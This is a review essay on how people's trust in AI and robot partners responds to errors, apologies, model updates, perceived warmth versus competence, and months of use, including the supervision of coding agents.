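*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, by Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), seems at first to contradict this. In their experiment, 577 adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. Those who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid $0.25. The difference was not significant. But the experiment showed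 participants the result of every attempt, so failures on complex diagrams were as easy to notice as failures on simple ones.

The bids also show that people can react mildly to a machine's mistakes. They averaged $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, a range of $0.06. Someone who assumed the tool would keep failing at the rate already seen, and who wanted only to maximise their expected winnings, would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25, a range of $0.20. For an ideal judge with a prior worth ten trials, the range would have been $0.10. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so doubts about their own skill may explain part of the gap. The experiment had no human partner for comparison, but it gives no sign that people overreact to machine errors.

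### Human and machine partners with the same record

The cleanest comparison pairs people with either a human or a machine that makes the same mistakes. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024), 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults played a word-guessing game with a partner on video, either a woman or a small humanoid robot. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three made-up names for an unfamiliar object, and the player then chose a name and learned the right answer. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

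At the start, 61% of children followed the woman and 62% followed the robot, compared with 82% and 80% of adults. After the mistakes began, the researchers found no overall difference between the woman and the robot in either age group. With 84 people per partner in each age group, they could have missed a small difference but probably not a large one.

One difference was that children aged six and seven were more likely to keep following a robot that apologised than a woman who did, with odds about 3.3 times as high. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that older children heard the woman's apology as mere politeness and the robot's as sincere. The result needs replicating because it came from an exploratory analysis and the plausible range for the odds ratio is wide, from 1.1 to 10.2.

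In a laboratory study in Delft, *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, Guo (2026) had 40 people build figures out of blocks by following spoken instructions from a teammate in the same room. Half worked with a human who followed a script and half with a robot. The first round went well. In the second, the teammate left out a block and then admitted the mistake. Before the third, the teammate apologised, explained what had gone wrong and promised to be more careful. The instructions in that round were correct. Participants rated the teammate after each round.

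| Average rating | Teammate | After round 1 | After the mistake | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Human | 6.32 | 4.31 | 5.96 |
| Competence | Robot | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |
| Benevolence | Human | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.58 |
| Benevolence | Robot | 3.36 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| Willingness to depend | Human | 6.10 | 4.35 | 5.70 |
| Willingness to depend | Robot | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.92 |

Overall trust fell by about 1.3 points for the human and 0.3 for the robot, although Guo had predicted that the robot would lose more because people are thought to expect near-perfection from machines. Competence ratings fell by similar amounts for both and account for only about 0.07 of that difference of almost one point. The rest comes from the other two ratings. The robot seemed more caring after it took the blame, and people had been less willing to depend on it from the beginning, so their willingness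 had less room to fall.

The study is small, and Guo assigned people to groups partly by availability. Each estimated fall in competence is uncertain by about half a point, so a moderate difference between human and robot could still exist. Still, the results show how a single trust score can suggest a double standard that is absent from judgements of competence.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found a larger difference, in favour of the machine. In its fourth experiment, participants discussed reasoning questions with a language model or another person and learned the right answer after each discussion. The adviser had previously been right either every time or half the time. Participants followed the language model 83% of the time and the human 65%, although the model may have given better arguments.

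Past accuracy also affected people's reliance on the language model more than their reliance on the human. In these experiments, reliance on language models tended to start high and fall only when people saw errors, so a mixed record probably reduced reliance on the model more. People can therefore penalise a machine more than a person for its mistakes and still rely on the machine more overall.

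High expectations might make trust in AI fragile. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, asked 102 students whether they would prefer guidance from an AI or a person in 30 imagined situations. They analysed the choices and response times with a model in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries, which decides the choice. Evidence built up towards the AI at an average rate of 1.26 for factual questions, and towards the human at 0.70 for personal ones. Students started with almost no bias towards either.

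Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas suggest that such quick acceptance of AI could help explain why trust in it collapses after errors, but nobody in their study saw an error. A strong preference for AI would be fragile only if it rested on a weak prior, and we cannot tell from the students' choices how strong their priors were.

The ball game could test for a double standard directly. Every player would get the same suggestions, but half the players would believe the suggestions came from another person. Before the first round, the researchers would ask players how often they expected their partner to be right. They would then compare each player's change in belief with the Bayesian benchmark.

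### Apologies, denials and promises from a machine

In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) compared ways to repair trust in an AI. They had 300 people judge whether a simulated AI had correctly identified shapes or animals. Half the items were familiar, such as circles or dogs, so people could see the AI's mistakes. The others were invented shapes or obscure animals, so people had to decide whether to believe the AI.

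The AI was right on eight of the first ten items, two of the next ten and eight of the last ten. Before the last ten, it displayed an apology, a denial, a promise to do better, an announcement that its model had been updated, or no message.

People used the familiar items to judge the AI on the unfamiliar ones. The odds that they accepted its answer about an unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high if it had just identified a familiar one correctly. Their trust fell by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale during the bad run. The next table gives the difference in final trust between each message and no message, calculated from the paper's comparisons between pairs of messages.

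| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

Announcing an update raised trust by about as much as the bad run had lowered it. Apology worked significantly better than denial, as Kim and colleagues found for human errors of skill, but the paper reports no significant difference between apology and no message. Many people found the denial deceptive because they had seen the AI get familiar items wrong. Some thought a machine could not make a sincere promise, or that it must already have been doing its best.

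The AI's accuracy rose to 80% in every group, so a real improvement followed every announcement of an update. Adding a group that saw the announcement but no improvement would show how long the announcement alone can keep trust high.

### What a model update should change

An update can restore trust in a machine in a way no individual person can, because it gives users reason to think that the old record describes a different system. A developer can replace an entire model overnight and keep its name and appearance. A human adviser can apologise, promise to do better or take a course, but remains the same person and usually improves slowly. The nearest human equivalent to an update is a firm giving a client a new adviser, which does not restore trust in the old one.

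People seem to find machine corrections more believable than human ones. In *To Err is Human, To Correct is Algorithmic*, Sun and Cryder (2020) had 761 people read a scenario in one of six domains and choose between an algorithm and a human that had each corrected a similar mistake. People trusted the algorithm's correction more. The scenarios were hypothetical, so participants risked nothing by trusting the algorithm.

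It can be rational to trust a system more after an announced update, even if its later accuracy would have been the same without the announcement. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, a judge might start by estimating the AI's accuracy at 70%, with a prior worth ten trials. The AI got 18 of the 30 items right, so a judge who counts them all would end with an estimate of 62.5%. A judge who believes that the update produced a new system would combine the same prior with only the last ten items and estimate 75%.

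How far the announcement should change the estimate depends on how likely it is that the update fixed the problem:

new estimate = q × accuracy if fixed + (1 − q) × old estimate

where q is the probability of a real fix. Suppose an assistant has been right 40% of the time and a fix would raise this to 80%. Before any announcement, the judge thinks there is an even chance that the developer has fixed the fault, which gives an estimate of 60%. If the developer announces an update after 90% of real fixes but also after 60% of failed ones, the announcement raises q only from 50% to 60%, and the estimate to 64%. If the developer only announced real fixes, the estimate would rise to 80%.

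The first few results after the update are far more informative than the announcement. In this example, one success raises q from 60% to 75%, and three in a row raise it to 92%. A failure on the first try instead lowers it to 33%. It therefore makes sense to check a system's work closely just after an update.

The same reasoning applies to a system that was working well. If the judge who started at 70% sees an assistant get 95 out of 100 answers right, the estimate rises to about 93%. A major update might justify counting that record for only a tenth as much, which lowers the estimate to about 83%. That is below the 90% break-even point in the earlier checking example, so the judge should start checking again. An update to an unrelated function should not change the estimate.

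### Predictions that carry over to machines

As predicted, a good reputation seems easier to lose than to gain, about equally for machines and people. In the word-guessing game, most children and adults still followed their partner after one mistake. After two, no more than 43% of children in any group did, although the partner had been right in four of the six rounds. Someone who started with a 50% prior worth two trials and counted every round equally would still have given the partner a 63% chance of being right, far better than the one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. Players may have concluded, correctly, that the partner had changed.

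The prediction about intentions held only for children. Some partners in the game pointed at the player after each mistake and said they had given the wrong answer on purpose. Children stopped following these partners sooner than partners who made honest mistakes. Adults recognised the bad intent but followed both kinds of partner about equally often. The game measured what players did, so adults might still have rated the hostile partners as less competent.

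The theory that people lose more confidence in a machine when it fails an easy task than when it fails a hard one has mixed support. In the diagram experiment, the difficulty of the failed task had no significant effect on bids, but people's general expectations of AI fell slightly more after failures on simple diagrams. Dreyfuss and Raux's earlier finding that people lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem supports the theory more clearly.

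It is also unclear whether high expectations protect a machine from its early failures. In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI more after its good start also trusted it more after its bad run. They may have given less weight to its mistakes, or they may simply tend to give higher ratings.

Kim and colleagues also found that denial works better than apology after an accusation of dishonesty, but none of the studies reviewed here tests this for machines. The AI in Pareek and colleagues' study had to account only for identification errors. To test the finding, researchers would need to accuse a machine of deliberately misleading people and leave those people unable to check whether it had.

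## Does competence alone decide which agents people want to work with?

In the ball game, the player and the partner had the same goal, so a more accurate partner was always better. People also deal with agents whose aims partly conflict with their own, such as software that negotiates for the other side, and a more skilled agent of this kind can leave them worse off.

In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had 501 people play a game with artificial agents that differed in aims and skill. People strongly preferred the agents they saw as warm. Seeing an agent as competent did not make them keener to play with it, and in two of the three studies it made them less keen.

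### The Coins game

Coins is a two-player game played on an 11-by-11 grid. Each player has a colour, and coins of both colours appear at random. Players pick up coins by walking onto them and earn one point for any coin. If a player picks up a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

A selfish player should take every coin in reach, but the two players score most together if each takes only coins of their own colour. At the rate McKee and colleagues used, about 18 coins appear in a one-minute game. If nine are of each colour and both players take only their own, each scores 9. If both take whatever is nearest, each gains about 9 points from the coins they pick up but loses about 9, because the other player takes about 4.5 coins of their colour at a penalty of 2 points each.

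An observer can therefore judge a player's intentions from which coins it takes, and its skill from how efficiently it collects them.

### Four agents and three studies

The researchers trained their agents by reinforcement learning, with each agent playing against itself for 50 million steps. They controlled how much an agent valued the other player's points with the formula

value = own reward × cos θ + other player's reward × sin θ

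The selfish agents had θ = 0°, so only their own points counted. The prosocial agents had θ = 45°, which gives both players' points equal weight. Taking a coin of the wrong colour gives the taker one point and takes two from the other player, so the prosocial agents learned to avoid it.

To vary skill, the researchers made one selfish and one prosocial agent error-prone by giving each of their moves a 50% chance of being replaced with a random one. The other two agents had no moves replaced.

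In Study 1, 101 people played 12 one-minute games, meeting every agent several times and earning $0.10 per point. After each game they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent was. After every second game they said which of the last two agents they preferred. Study 2 repeated this with 99 people and added two points to every outcome, so nobody could lose points. In Study 3, 301 people each met a single agent and then chose whether to play with it again.

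People's ratings followed the settings. The table gives the average warmth and competence ratings on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Rating | Agents | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Prosocial | 2.52 | 2.48 | 2.14 |
| Warmth | Selfish | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Competence | Steady | 2.53 | 2.49 | 2.75 |
| Competence | Error-prone | 2.00 | 1.95 | 1.95 |

An agent's aims affected its warmth ratings much more than random moves affected its competence ratings, even though half of an error-prone agent's moves were random. People seem to recognize an agent's greed more easily than its lack of skill in one minute of play.

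People did not judge competence and warmth fully independently. In Studies 1 and 2, they rated selfish agents as slightly more competent than prosocial ones, and error-prone agents as slightly warmer than steady ones. An agent that takes every coin looks more effective than one that walks past half of them, and an agent that keeps missing other people's coins looks less greedy than it is.

### Perception and score as predictors

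McKee and colleagues compared three models for predicting people's preferences, each using different information: the points people had scored with each agent, which agents they had met, or how warm and competent they thought the agents were. The next table shows R², which is roughly the share of the variation in preferences that each model explains. Study 3 used a different version of R² for its yes-or-no choice, so its figures are not comparable with the others.

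| Predictor | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Which agents people met | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Perceived warmth and competence | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

People's perceptions of the agents predicted their preferences best every time. This is partly because the game never displayed a running score. Players saw only the last three coins anyone had picked up, so they had to rely on their impressions. People also rated the agents just before stating a preference, and they may have called an agent warm because they already liked it. The middle row of the table is safer evidence that the agents' behaviour affected preferences, because the researchers controlled which agents people met.

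Perceived warmth predicted people's preferences more strongly than perceived competence did. In Study 1, each additional point of perceived warmth multiplied the odds of preferring an agent by 2.23, while each additional point of perceived competence multiplied them by 0.78. In Study 2, the figures were 2.63 and about 0.81. People therefore tended to prefer agents they thought were less competent, which the researchers had not expected.

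### Why skill can count against a partner

People preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish ones. Between the two selfish agents, they preferred the one that made errors.

The payoffs of the original game explain much of this. Each coin of the player's colour that the partner takes leaves the player three points worse off, because they lose two points and miss the one they could have earned by collecting it. Suppose nine such coins appear and the player collects those the partner leaves. If a steady selfish partner takes four, the player scores 5 − 8 = −3. If an error-prone one takes two, the player scores 7 − 4 = 3, which is six points more than with the more skilled partner.

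In the original game, players had a lot to lose from a skilled selfish partner but little to gain from a skilled prosocial one. When a prosocial partner collects its own coins, the player gains nothing. Its steadiness helps the player only because it rarely steps on the wrong coin by accident.

Lost points are probably not the whole explanation. The negative effect of competence shrank after controlling for score, but it remained significant in Studies 1 and 2. Study 2 also made an active partner less harmful by giving the player two points whenever the partner picked up a coin of its own colour. If the steady selfish partner collects nine of its own coins and the error-prone one five, and they steal four and two as before, the player scores 33 with the steady partner and 31 with the error-prone one. The player could do better with the error-prone partner by taking the coins it leaves behind,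 but people still preferred that partner even though skilled selfishness was no longer clearly bad for the score.

Many players seem to have reacted to being robbed as well as to what they lost. One said a selfish agent seemed to be "taunting me", and another wanted to delete one from the game. Players who took coins from prosocial agents often felt guilty.

In the journal version, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2024) suggest that the instructions may have made the game seem competitive, so that people took selfishness as a sign of competence. The negative effect of competence would then partly reflect a dislike of selfishness. They also note that the result may depend on their specific agents. An error rate of half of all moves is very high, and a partner that made only occasional errors might not have seemed any less threatening.

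### Partner choice

In Study 3, people played one game and rated the agent. They then learned there would be one more game and chose whether to play it with the same agent or alone. McKee and colleagues borrowed this measure from evolutionary biology and behavioural economics, where researchers study how animals and people leave bad partners. It has an advantage over asking for an opinion because people have to play the next game as they chose, and their choice affects their pay. Each person met only one agent, so fatigue and the order of the agents could not influence the choice.

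Perceived warmth predicted this choice too, with each additional point multiplying the odds of staying by 2.10. The average prosocial agent scored 1.35 points higher on warmth than the average selfish one, a difference that corresponds to about 2.7 times the odds of staying. Perceived competence made no significant difference. The main text of the 2022 paper says competence did matter after controlling for score, but the paper's appendix and the 2024 version both report no significant effect (p = 0.44).

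People again stayed more often with the error-prone selfish agent than with the steady one. This part of the result did not rely on people's stated preferences.

However, people chose between playing with an agent and playing alone, and playing alone could earn them more points. If coins appeared at the usual rate, someone fast enough to reach all 18 would earn 54 points alone, but 45 with a perfectly considerate partner if each player took only their own coins. People may therefore have stayed with a prosocial agent more out of enjoyment, or a mistaken belief that a partner would help, than because they had calculated the points. A choice between two agents would avoid this problem, though it would not show whether people wanted either of them.

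### Low warmth in an AI partner

A partner's aims may matter even more when people know it is a machine. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleskiewicz, 2026), 400 people in the United States played one round of a trust game in which each could send up to ten tokens to another player.

Before the game, each participant read a short description of the other player as either a human or an AI agent, and as either a "partner" who wanted what was best for the participant or an "opponent" who wanted what was best for itself. The description also rated the player's skill at the game as 10/10 or 1/10.

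| Description | Tokens sent to a human | Tokens sent to an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| High warmth | 6.31 | 6.32 |
| Low warmth | 4.85 | 3.47 |

People trusted a well-meaning AI agent as much as a well-meaning human. Low warmth reduced the number of tokens they sent by about 1.5 when their partner was human and 2.9 when it was an AI agent. Samson and Zaleskiewicz had predicted that warmth would matter more for humans and competence more for AI. They suggest that a machine with goals of its own triggers a wider fear of AI turning against people.

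The difference between humans and AI is only just significant (p = 0.04), and people risked at most ten pence, since each token was worth a penny. The related study *Warmth and Competence in Human-AI Agent Interactions* found that warmth and competence both mattered less when people judged AI agents than when they judged humans. *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025) used repeated trust games and found no initial bias against AI, and people became more tolerant of uncooperative behaviour from AI than from humans. A single round with a described opponent may therefore exaggerate how much low warmth hurts an AI agent in the long run.

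The label "AI" can also put a player at a disadvantage when people hear nothing about warmth. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split without the third. Everyone was human, but the screen labelled some players as AI. In mixed groups, the players labelled as AI earned about 18% less.

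Exclusion accounted for only 29% of this gap. The rest came from worse terms in agreements that included the "AI". Players with one opponent of each kind first offered about 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.5 to the "AI". An experiment that recorded only whom people chose as partners would therefore have missed most of the penalty.

The gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds, although the players labelled as AI had the same abilities and incentives as everyone else. One possible reason is that low offers often succeeded, and when they did, the players who made them had no reason to offer more in the next round. Players did not know their own labels, so those labelled as AI could not tell why they were getting low offers. It also made little difference whether the instructions described the AI as independent or as acting for a human.

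### Generous bots that people overlooked

Behaving well helps a partner only if people can tell who behaved well. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues tested this in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, with 675 people and bots based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In each round, a "selector" had ten points and could ask two candidates one question. After reading their replies, the selector either gave the points to one candidate or kept them. The chosen candidate received 30 points and could return as many as they liked.

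The pairings changed every round, so selectors could learn about types of candidate but not build a relationship with any individual candidate. Half of the candidates in the mixed groups were bots. In the first study, nobody told the selectors this.

The bots returned 19.1 points on average and the humans 11.4. A selector who invested in a bot every time would have earned almost eight points more per round than one who always chose a human. Yet when selectors invested, they chose humans 53% of the time, which was not significantly different from an even split.

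The bots were easy to recognise in principle, because their replies were about two and a half times as long as humans' replies. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), a longer report on the same research, states that always picking the longer reply would have selected a bot in 95% of the rounds that included one. Selectors did not discover this rule. They expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.8 from humans, so they had largely averaged the two groups. By the last round, the bots' generosity had led selectors to expect 13.7 points from humans, who were returning only 9.7.

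In the second study, some selectors saw an icon showing whether each candidate was a human or a bot. This hurt the bots at first. In the first two rounds, selectors who invested chose humans 59% of the time, although they did not expect bots to return less. In the last five rounds, they chose humans only 42% of the time. By the final round, they expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from humans. These estimates were much closer to the actual returns, though still about two points too low for bots.

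The longer report adds a study with 18 rounds. Even without the icons, selectors eventually chose bots more often than humans, picking bots in 50% of rounds in the second half and humans in 41%. But selectors without icons also became more likely to keep their points, especially if their expectations had been inaccurate. Disclosure therefore affected whether selectors trusted anyone, as well as which candidate they chose.

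Like other trust games, these experiments are about goodwill rather than competence, but they show that the penalty for being a machine can disappear with experience. Godazgar and colleagues saw no clear change over a similar number of rounds, possibly because their players had no difference in behaviour to discover. In these experiments, selectors who could see the icons had repeated evidence that bots were the better choice.

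### When aims are shared

Competence matters much more when both sides clearly want the same result. Players in the ball game corrected good partners less than poor ones, and participants in the delegation experiment by Biswas and colleagues handed over more questions when they thought the assistant was accurate. Samson and Zaleskiewicz also cite research in which people solving chess puzzles in a team trusted highly competent teammates more, whether human or artificial. They cite a meta-analysis, too, in which traits related to a robot's competence had the largest effect on trust.

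Warmth still matters. Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues found in *Social perception in Human-AI teams* that both warmth and competence predicted how receptive people were to an AI teammate. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people played a collaborative game with two robots and chose the one they preferred. The paper describes a trade-off between performance and preference, so the most effective teammate is not always the most popular, even when nobody has a reason to compete.

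The answer depends partly on what competence means in a team. In the card game Hanabi, players win or lose together and can see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on one another's hints. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that agents' scores with other AI agents were only weakly related to their scores with people. Some types of agent did better than others in AI-only games but worse alongside humans. A person who dislikes an agent with an excellent record among other AI agents may therefore be correctly judging that it is not a competent partner for them.

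### The condition that reconciles the results

These findings fit together if competence makes a partner more attractive when people think its aims agree with theirs, and less attractive when they think its aims conflict. Suppose a partner succeeds at what it attempts with probability c. With probability a, it is attempting something that gains the person 10 points, and otherwise something that loses them 10. Its expected value to the person is

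value = 10 × c × (2a − 1)

If a is 0.9, raising the partner's skill from 0.2 to 0.8 raises its value from 1.6 to 6.4 points. If a is 0.3, the same improvement lowers its value from −0.8 to −3.2. At 0.5, skill makes no difference. If a hostile success loses the person 30 points instead of 10, they should want a more skilled partner only if a is above 0.75. Someone who fears serious harm from a machine could therefore sensibly prefer a less capable one even if they think it will probably help.

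The evidence for this condition comes mostly from comparing experiments that also measured different things. The Coins studies asked whom people wanted to play with, while most experiments with shared aims measured trust or reliance. A person might rely heavily on a skilled partner they would prefer not to work with.

The agents in Coins varied separately in their aims and skill, but McKee and colleagues' models of preference assumed that perceived competence had the same effect for every agent. The models therefore cannot show whether skill made people more likely to prefer prosocial agents but less likely to prefer selfish ones.

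Samson and Zaleskiewicz found that people sent slightly more to skilled players in general, with no sign that this effect depended on warmth (p = 0.80). The reported standard errors imply a margin of roughly 1.3 tokens either way on the difference in effect between high- and low-warmth players, so a strong reversal for low-warmth players should have been visible. This is evidence against such a dependence, but it is hard to know what people thought a skill of 10/10 meant in a game where the other player only has to decide how much to give back. If they took it as a general compliment, it would raise trust whatever the player's aims.

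Changing one rule could make Coins a better test. If every coin gave both players a point, whatever its colour, an agent that took every coin it could reach would help the other player instead of harming them. The steady selfish agent plays this way, and it was the least popular partner in the original game. Under the new rule it should become one of the most popular, and people should prefer it to the error-prone selfish agent. If they still preferred the agent that made errors, a conflict of aims could not be the reason.

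## What happens to trust over weeks and months of use?

Most experiments on trust in artificial agents give people a single session. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found little sign that reliance on language models grew during a session. In records of real work, by contrast, people start cautiously and hand over more as they gain experience. But over several months their tasks, their skills and the agent itself also change, so greater use doesn't necessarily mean that people have become better judges of the agent.

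### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

The largest record comes from Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic that edits files and runs commands for programmers. At the time of the study, users had to approve every action by default, but they could choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions chose it in over 40%.

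More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and the next.

People can interrupt an agent more as they come to trust it more, because they supervise it differently. While they approve each action, they can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they approve everything automatically, they have to watch the agent and stop it when something goes wrong. Anthropic describes this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them.

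This shift probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Suppose users interrupt at one rate when they approve by hand and another when they approve automatically, regardless of experience. If all sessions have the same number of turns, those rates would have to be 1% by hand and 21% automatically for the overall figure to rise from 5% to 9%. A gap that wide is possible, but it is more likely that experienced users also set harder tasks, as Anthropic suggests, or became quicker to notice problems.

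Many interruptions also had nothing to do with mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in about 32%. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

Counting interruptions also misses most disagreements. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with various coding agents from programmers who agreed to share them. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns, but in another 45.7% they let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure.

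### Why experience may not be the cause

The figures for new users include everyone who tries Claude Code, but the figures for 750 sessions include only those who keep using it. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and published its results five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day or more. These people may have been unusually comfortable with automation from the start.

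Selection of this kind could produce the whole increase in automatic approval. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If 12 of the 20 and 18 of the 80 are still using the agent after 750 sessions, the share who approve automatically doubles to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour.

The default settings may also have contributed, since a user who would have preferred automatic approval from the first day might have taken weeks to find the option. Users may also have given up little checking by turning off the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them. In August 2026 the company made automated review the default for new sessions on most plans, so later figures will be weaker evidence of what users choose.

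People may have changed how they supervised the agent because they were giving it different jobs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%.

Finally, the agent was improving, so a user's 750th session often ran on a better model than their tenth. Anthropic argues that better models can't be the only cause of growing autonomy, because the length of the longest turns rose smoothly across model releases. This is fairly weak evidence, since users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, and the rest of the product was improving between releases.

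Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Calibrated trust would produce this pattern on average, but the averages don't show whether staff stopped intervening in the sessions where the agent no longer needed help.

Surveys of programmers suggest that use can grow much faster than trust. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) found that heavier users trusted their tools somewhat more but worried just as much about relying on them too heavily. The survey has the same selection problem, because people who trust a tool are more likely to use it a lot. In a workplace diary study summarised in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), developers came to see AI tools as more useful and enjoyable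 after regular use, but their views of how trustworthy the tools were did not change.

People can also give an agent more freedom because its mistakes have become less harmful. The 203 developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) wanted agents to be reliable before giving them more autonomy, but they also wanted to limit what the agents could do, see their actions clearly and be able to undo them. A programmer who starts making backups can sensibly check an agent's work less, even if their opinion of its competence hasn't changed.

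### Five weeks with an AI teammate

A study that follows the same people avoids some of these problems. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) had 17 teams of undergraduates solve problems with an AI teammate called Alex Ivy in online chats of about ten minutes, once a week for five weeks. The main analysis covers 48 students and leaves out the third session, which a technical fault spoiled.

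Alex joined in when a program detected a suitable moment, such as when a team agreed too quickly or a member went quiet. For nine teams, it challenged their ideas and raised other points of view. For the other eight, it encouraged quiet members and acknowledged contributions the team had overlooked.

Students seemed to accept the supportive version socially from the beginning. In the first session, they used more social language in their replies than students with the challenging version did, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.095) and did not grow over the following weeks. They also used words such as "teammate" more often in spoken reflections after each session.

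Yet they rated the supportive version less helpful in every session. These ratings fit the earlier evidence that people judge warmth and competence separately, but they may also have been fair. The researchers had instructed the supportive version not to propose solutions or evaluate ideas, so it had little chance to show skill at the task.

Students rated Alex as more helpful in sessions where it wrote more. Their trust in AI before the study predicted neither their ratings nor how the ratings changed, although a study this small could easily miss a modest effect. Nixon and colleagues conclude that students kept adjusting their judgements to Alex's behaviour.

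That is calibration to how much the agent said, not to how good its contributions were. The study did not measure whether Alex's comments were correct or improved the teams' answers. An agent that wrote long but mistaken messages might have earned the same ratings. Alex also spoke when it detected a problem in the discussion, so it may have written more in the sessions where teams needed more help.

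Teams with the supportive version rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at first, but higher by the end. They may have become closer by putting up with Alex together rather than by coming to value it. Some students called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man", and the teams that found it least helpful improved most (r = 0.64). The researchers had also revised both versions after the first session, so students were partly reacting to a changed agent.

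### Two months of credit ratings

Studies of credit ratings come closer to measuring competence because they compare people's judgements with a recorded answer. *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports six studies in which people rated companies over three sessions, with advice from an AI system that was more accurate than they were.

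Lee, Woo and colleagues, in *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, describe two experiments with 257 business students in South Korea. Each student rated 30 companies on a 20-point scale over about two months. For each company, they made a first estimate, saw the AI's advice, and decided whether to change their answer. They learned how well they had done only at the end of each session of ten companies.

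Over time, the estimates students made before seeing the AI's advice moved closer to that advice. Journal of Management Studies' *The Confidence Equation*, a summary by the researchers, adds that accuracy improved and that people came to give the advice more weight. But they remained anchored to their own first impression of each company. In the two student experiments, participants agreed to change their answer in only about a third of ratings. When they disagreed strongly with the AI, they were more likely to change their answer but moved a smaller share of the way towards the advice.

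This anchoring differs from the lasting first impressions of a partner found in some experiments with changing aids. The students held on to their opinion of the company, which they could do whatever they thought of the AI. As a result, they gave good advice too little weight, as Yaniv's students did. The AI's typical error was about 2.5 points. If a student's typical error was 4 points and the errors were independent, the precision rule would give the AI a weight of 0.72. The ideal weight would be even higher if the student and the AI tended to make the same mistakes, which is likely because they used the same information. The bias was slightly stronger when the advice came from a human.

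Students' first estimates may move closer to the AI's because of practice, so this shift is weaker evidence of growing trust than it seems. Suppose the correct rating is 10, the AI's rating is 11 and a student would at first have given 15. If practice improves the student's estimate to 12, the gap between the student's rating and the AI's shrinks from 4 points to 1, even if the student ignores the AI.

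The effect also changed when students could see each company's rating from the previous year. Their first estimates then moved away from the AI's advice over time. *The Influences of AI Locus of Causality and Trust in AI* (Lee, Cho and Woo, 2026) found that people's own performance affected their trust in the AI, but that greater trust did not lead them to take more of its advice later.

### Growing use and better calibration

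Suppose two programmers, Ana and Ben, each give an agent 100 tasks a month. The agent gets 80 of them right every month. Both accept 20 tasks without checking in the first month and 40 in the sixth, so a record of use would show no difference between them. A record that included the agent's errors might look like this:

| | Both, first month | Ana, sixth month | Ben, sixth month |
|---|---|---|---|
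| Tasks accepted unchecked | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Errors in unchecked tasks | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Tasks checked | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Errors in checked tasks | 16 | 18 | 12 |

Ana has learned which tasks the agent does well, while Ben just checks fewer of them now. If each check takes away 1 point and catches every error, and each uncaught error takes away 10, Ana and Ben each lose 120 points in the first month. In the sixth month, Ana loses 80 and Ben loses 140.

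Ben may not notice, because he finds errors only when he checks. He found 16 in the first month but only 12 in the sixth, because he was checking less. The agent's success rate therefore seems to him to have risen from 84% to 88%.

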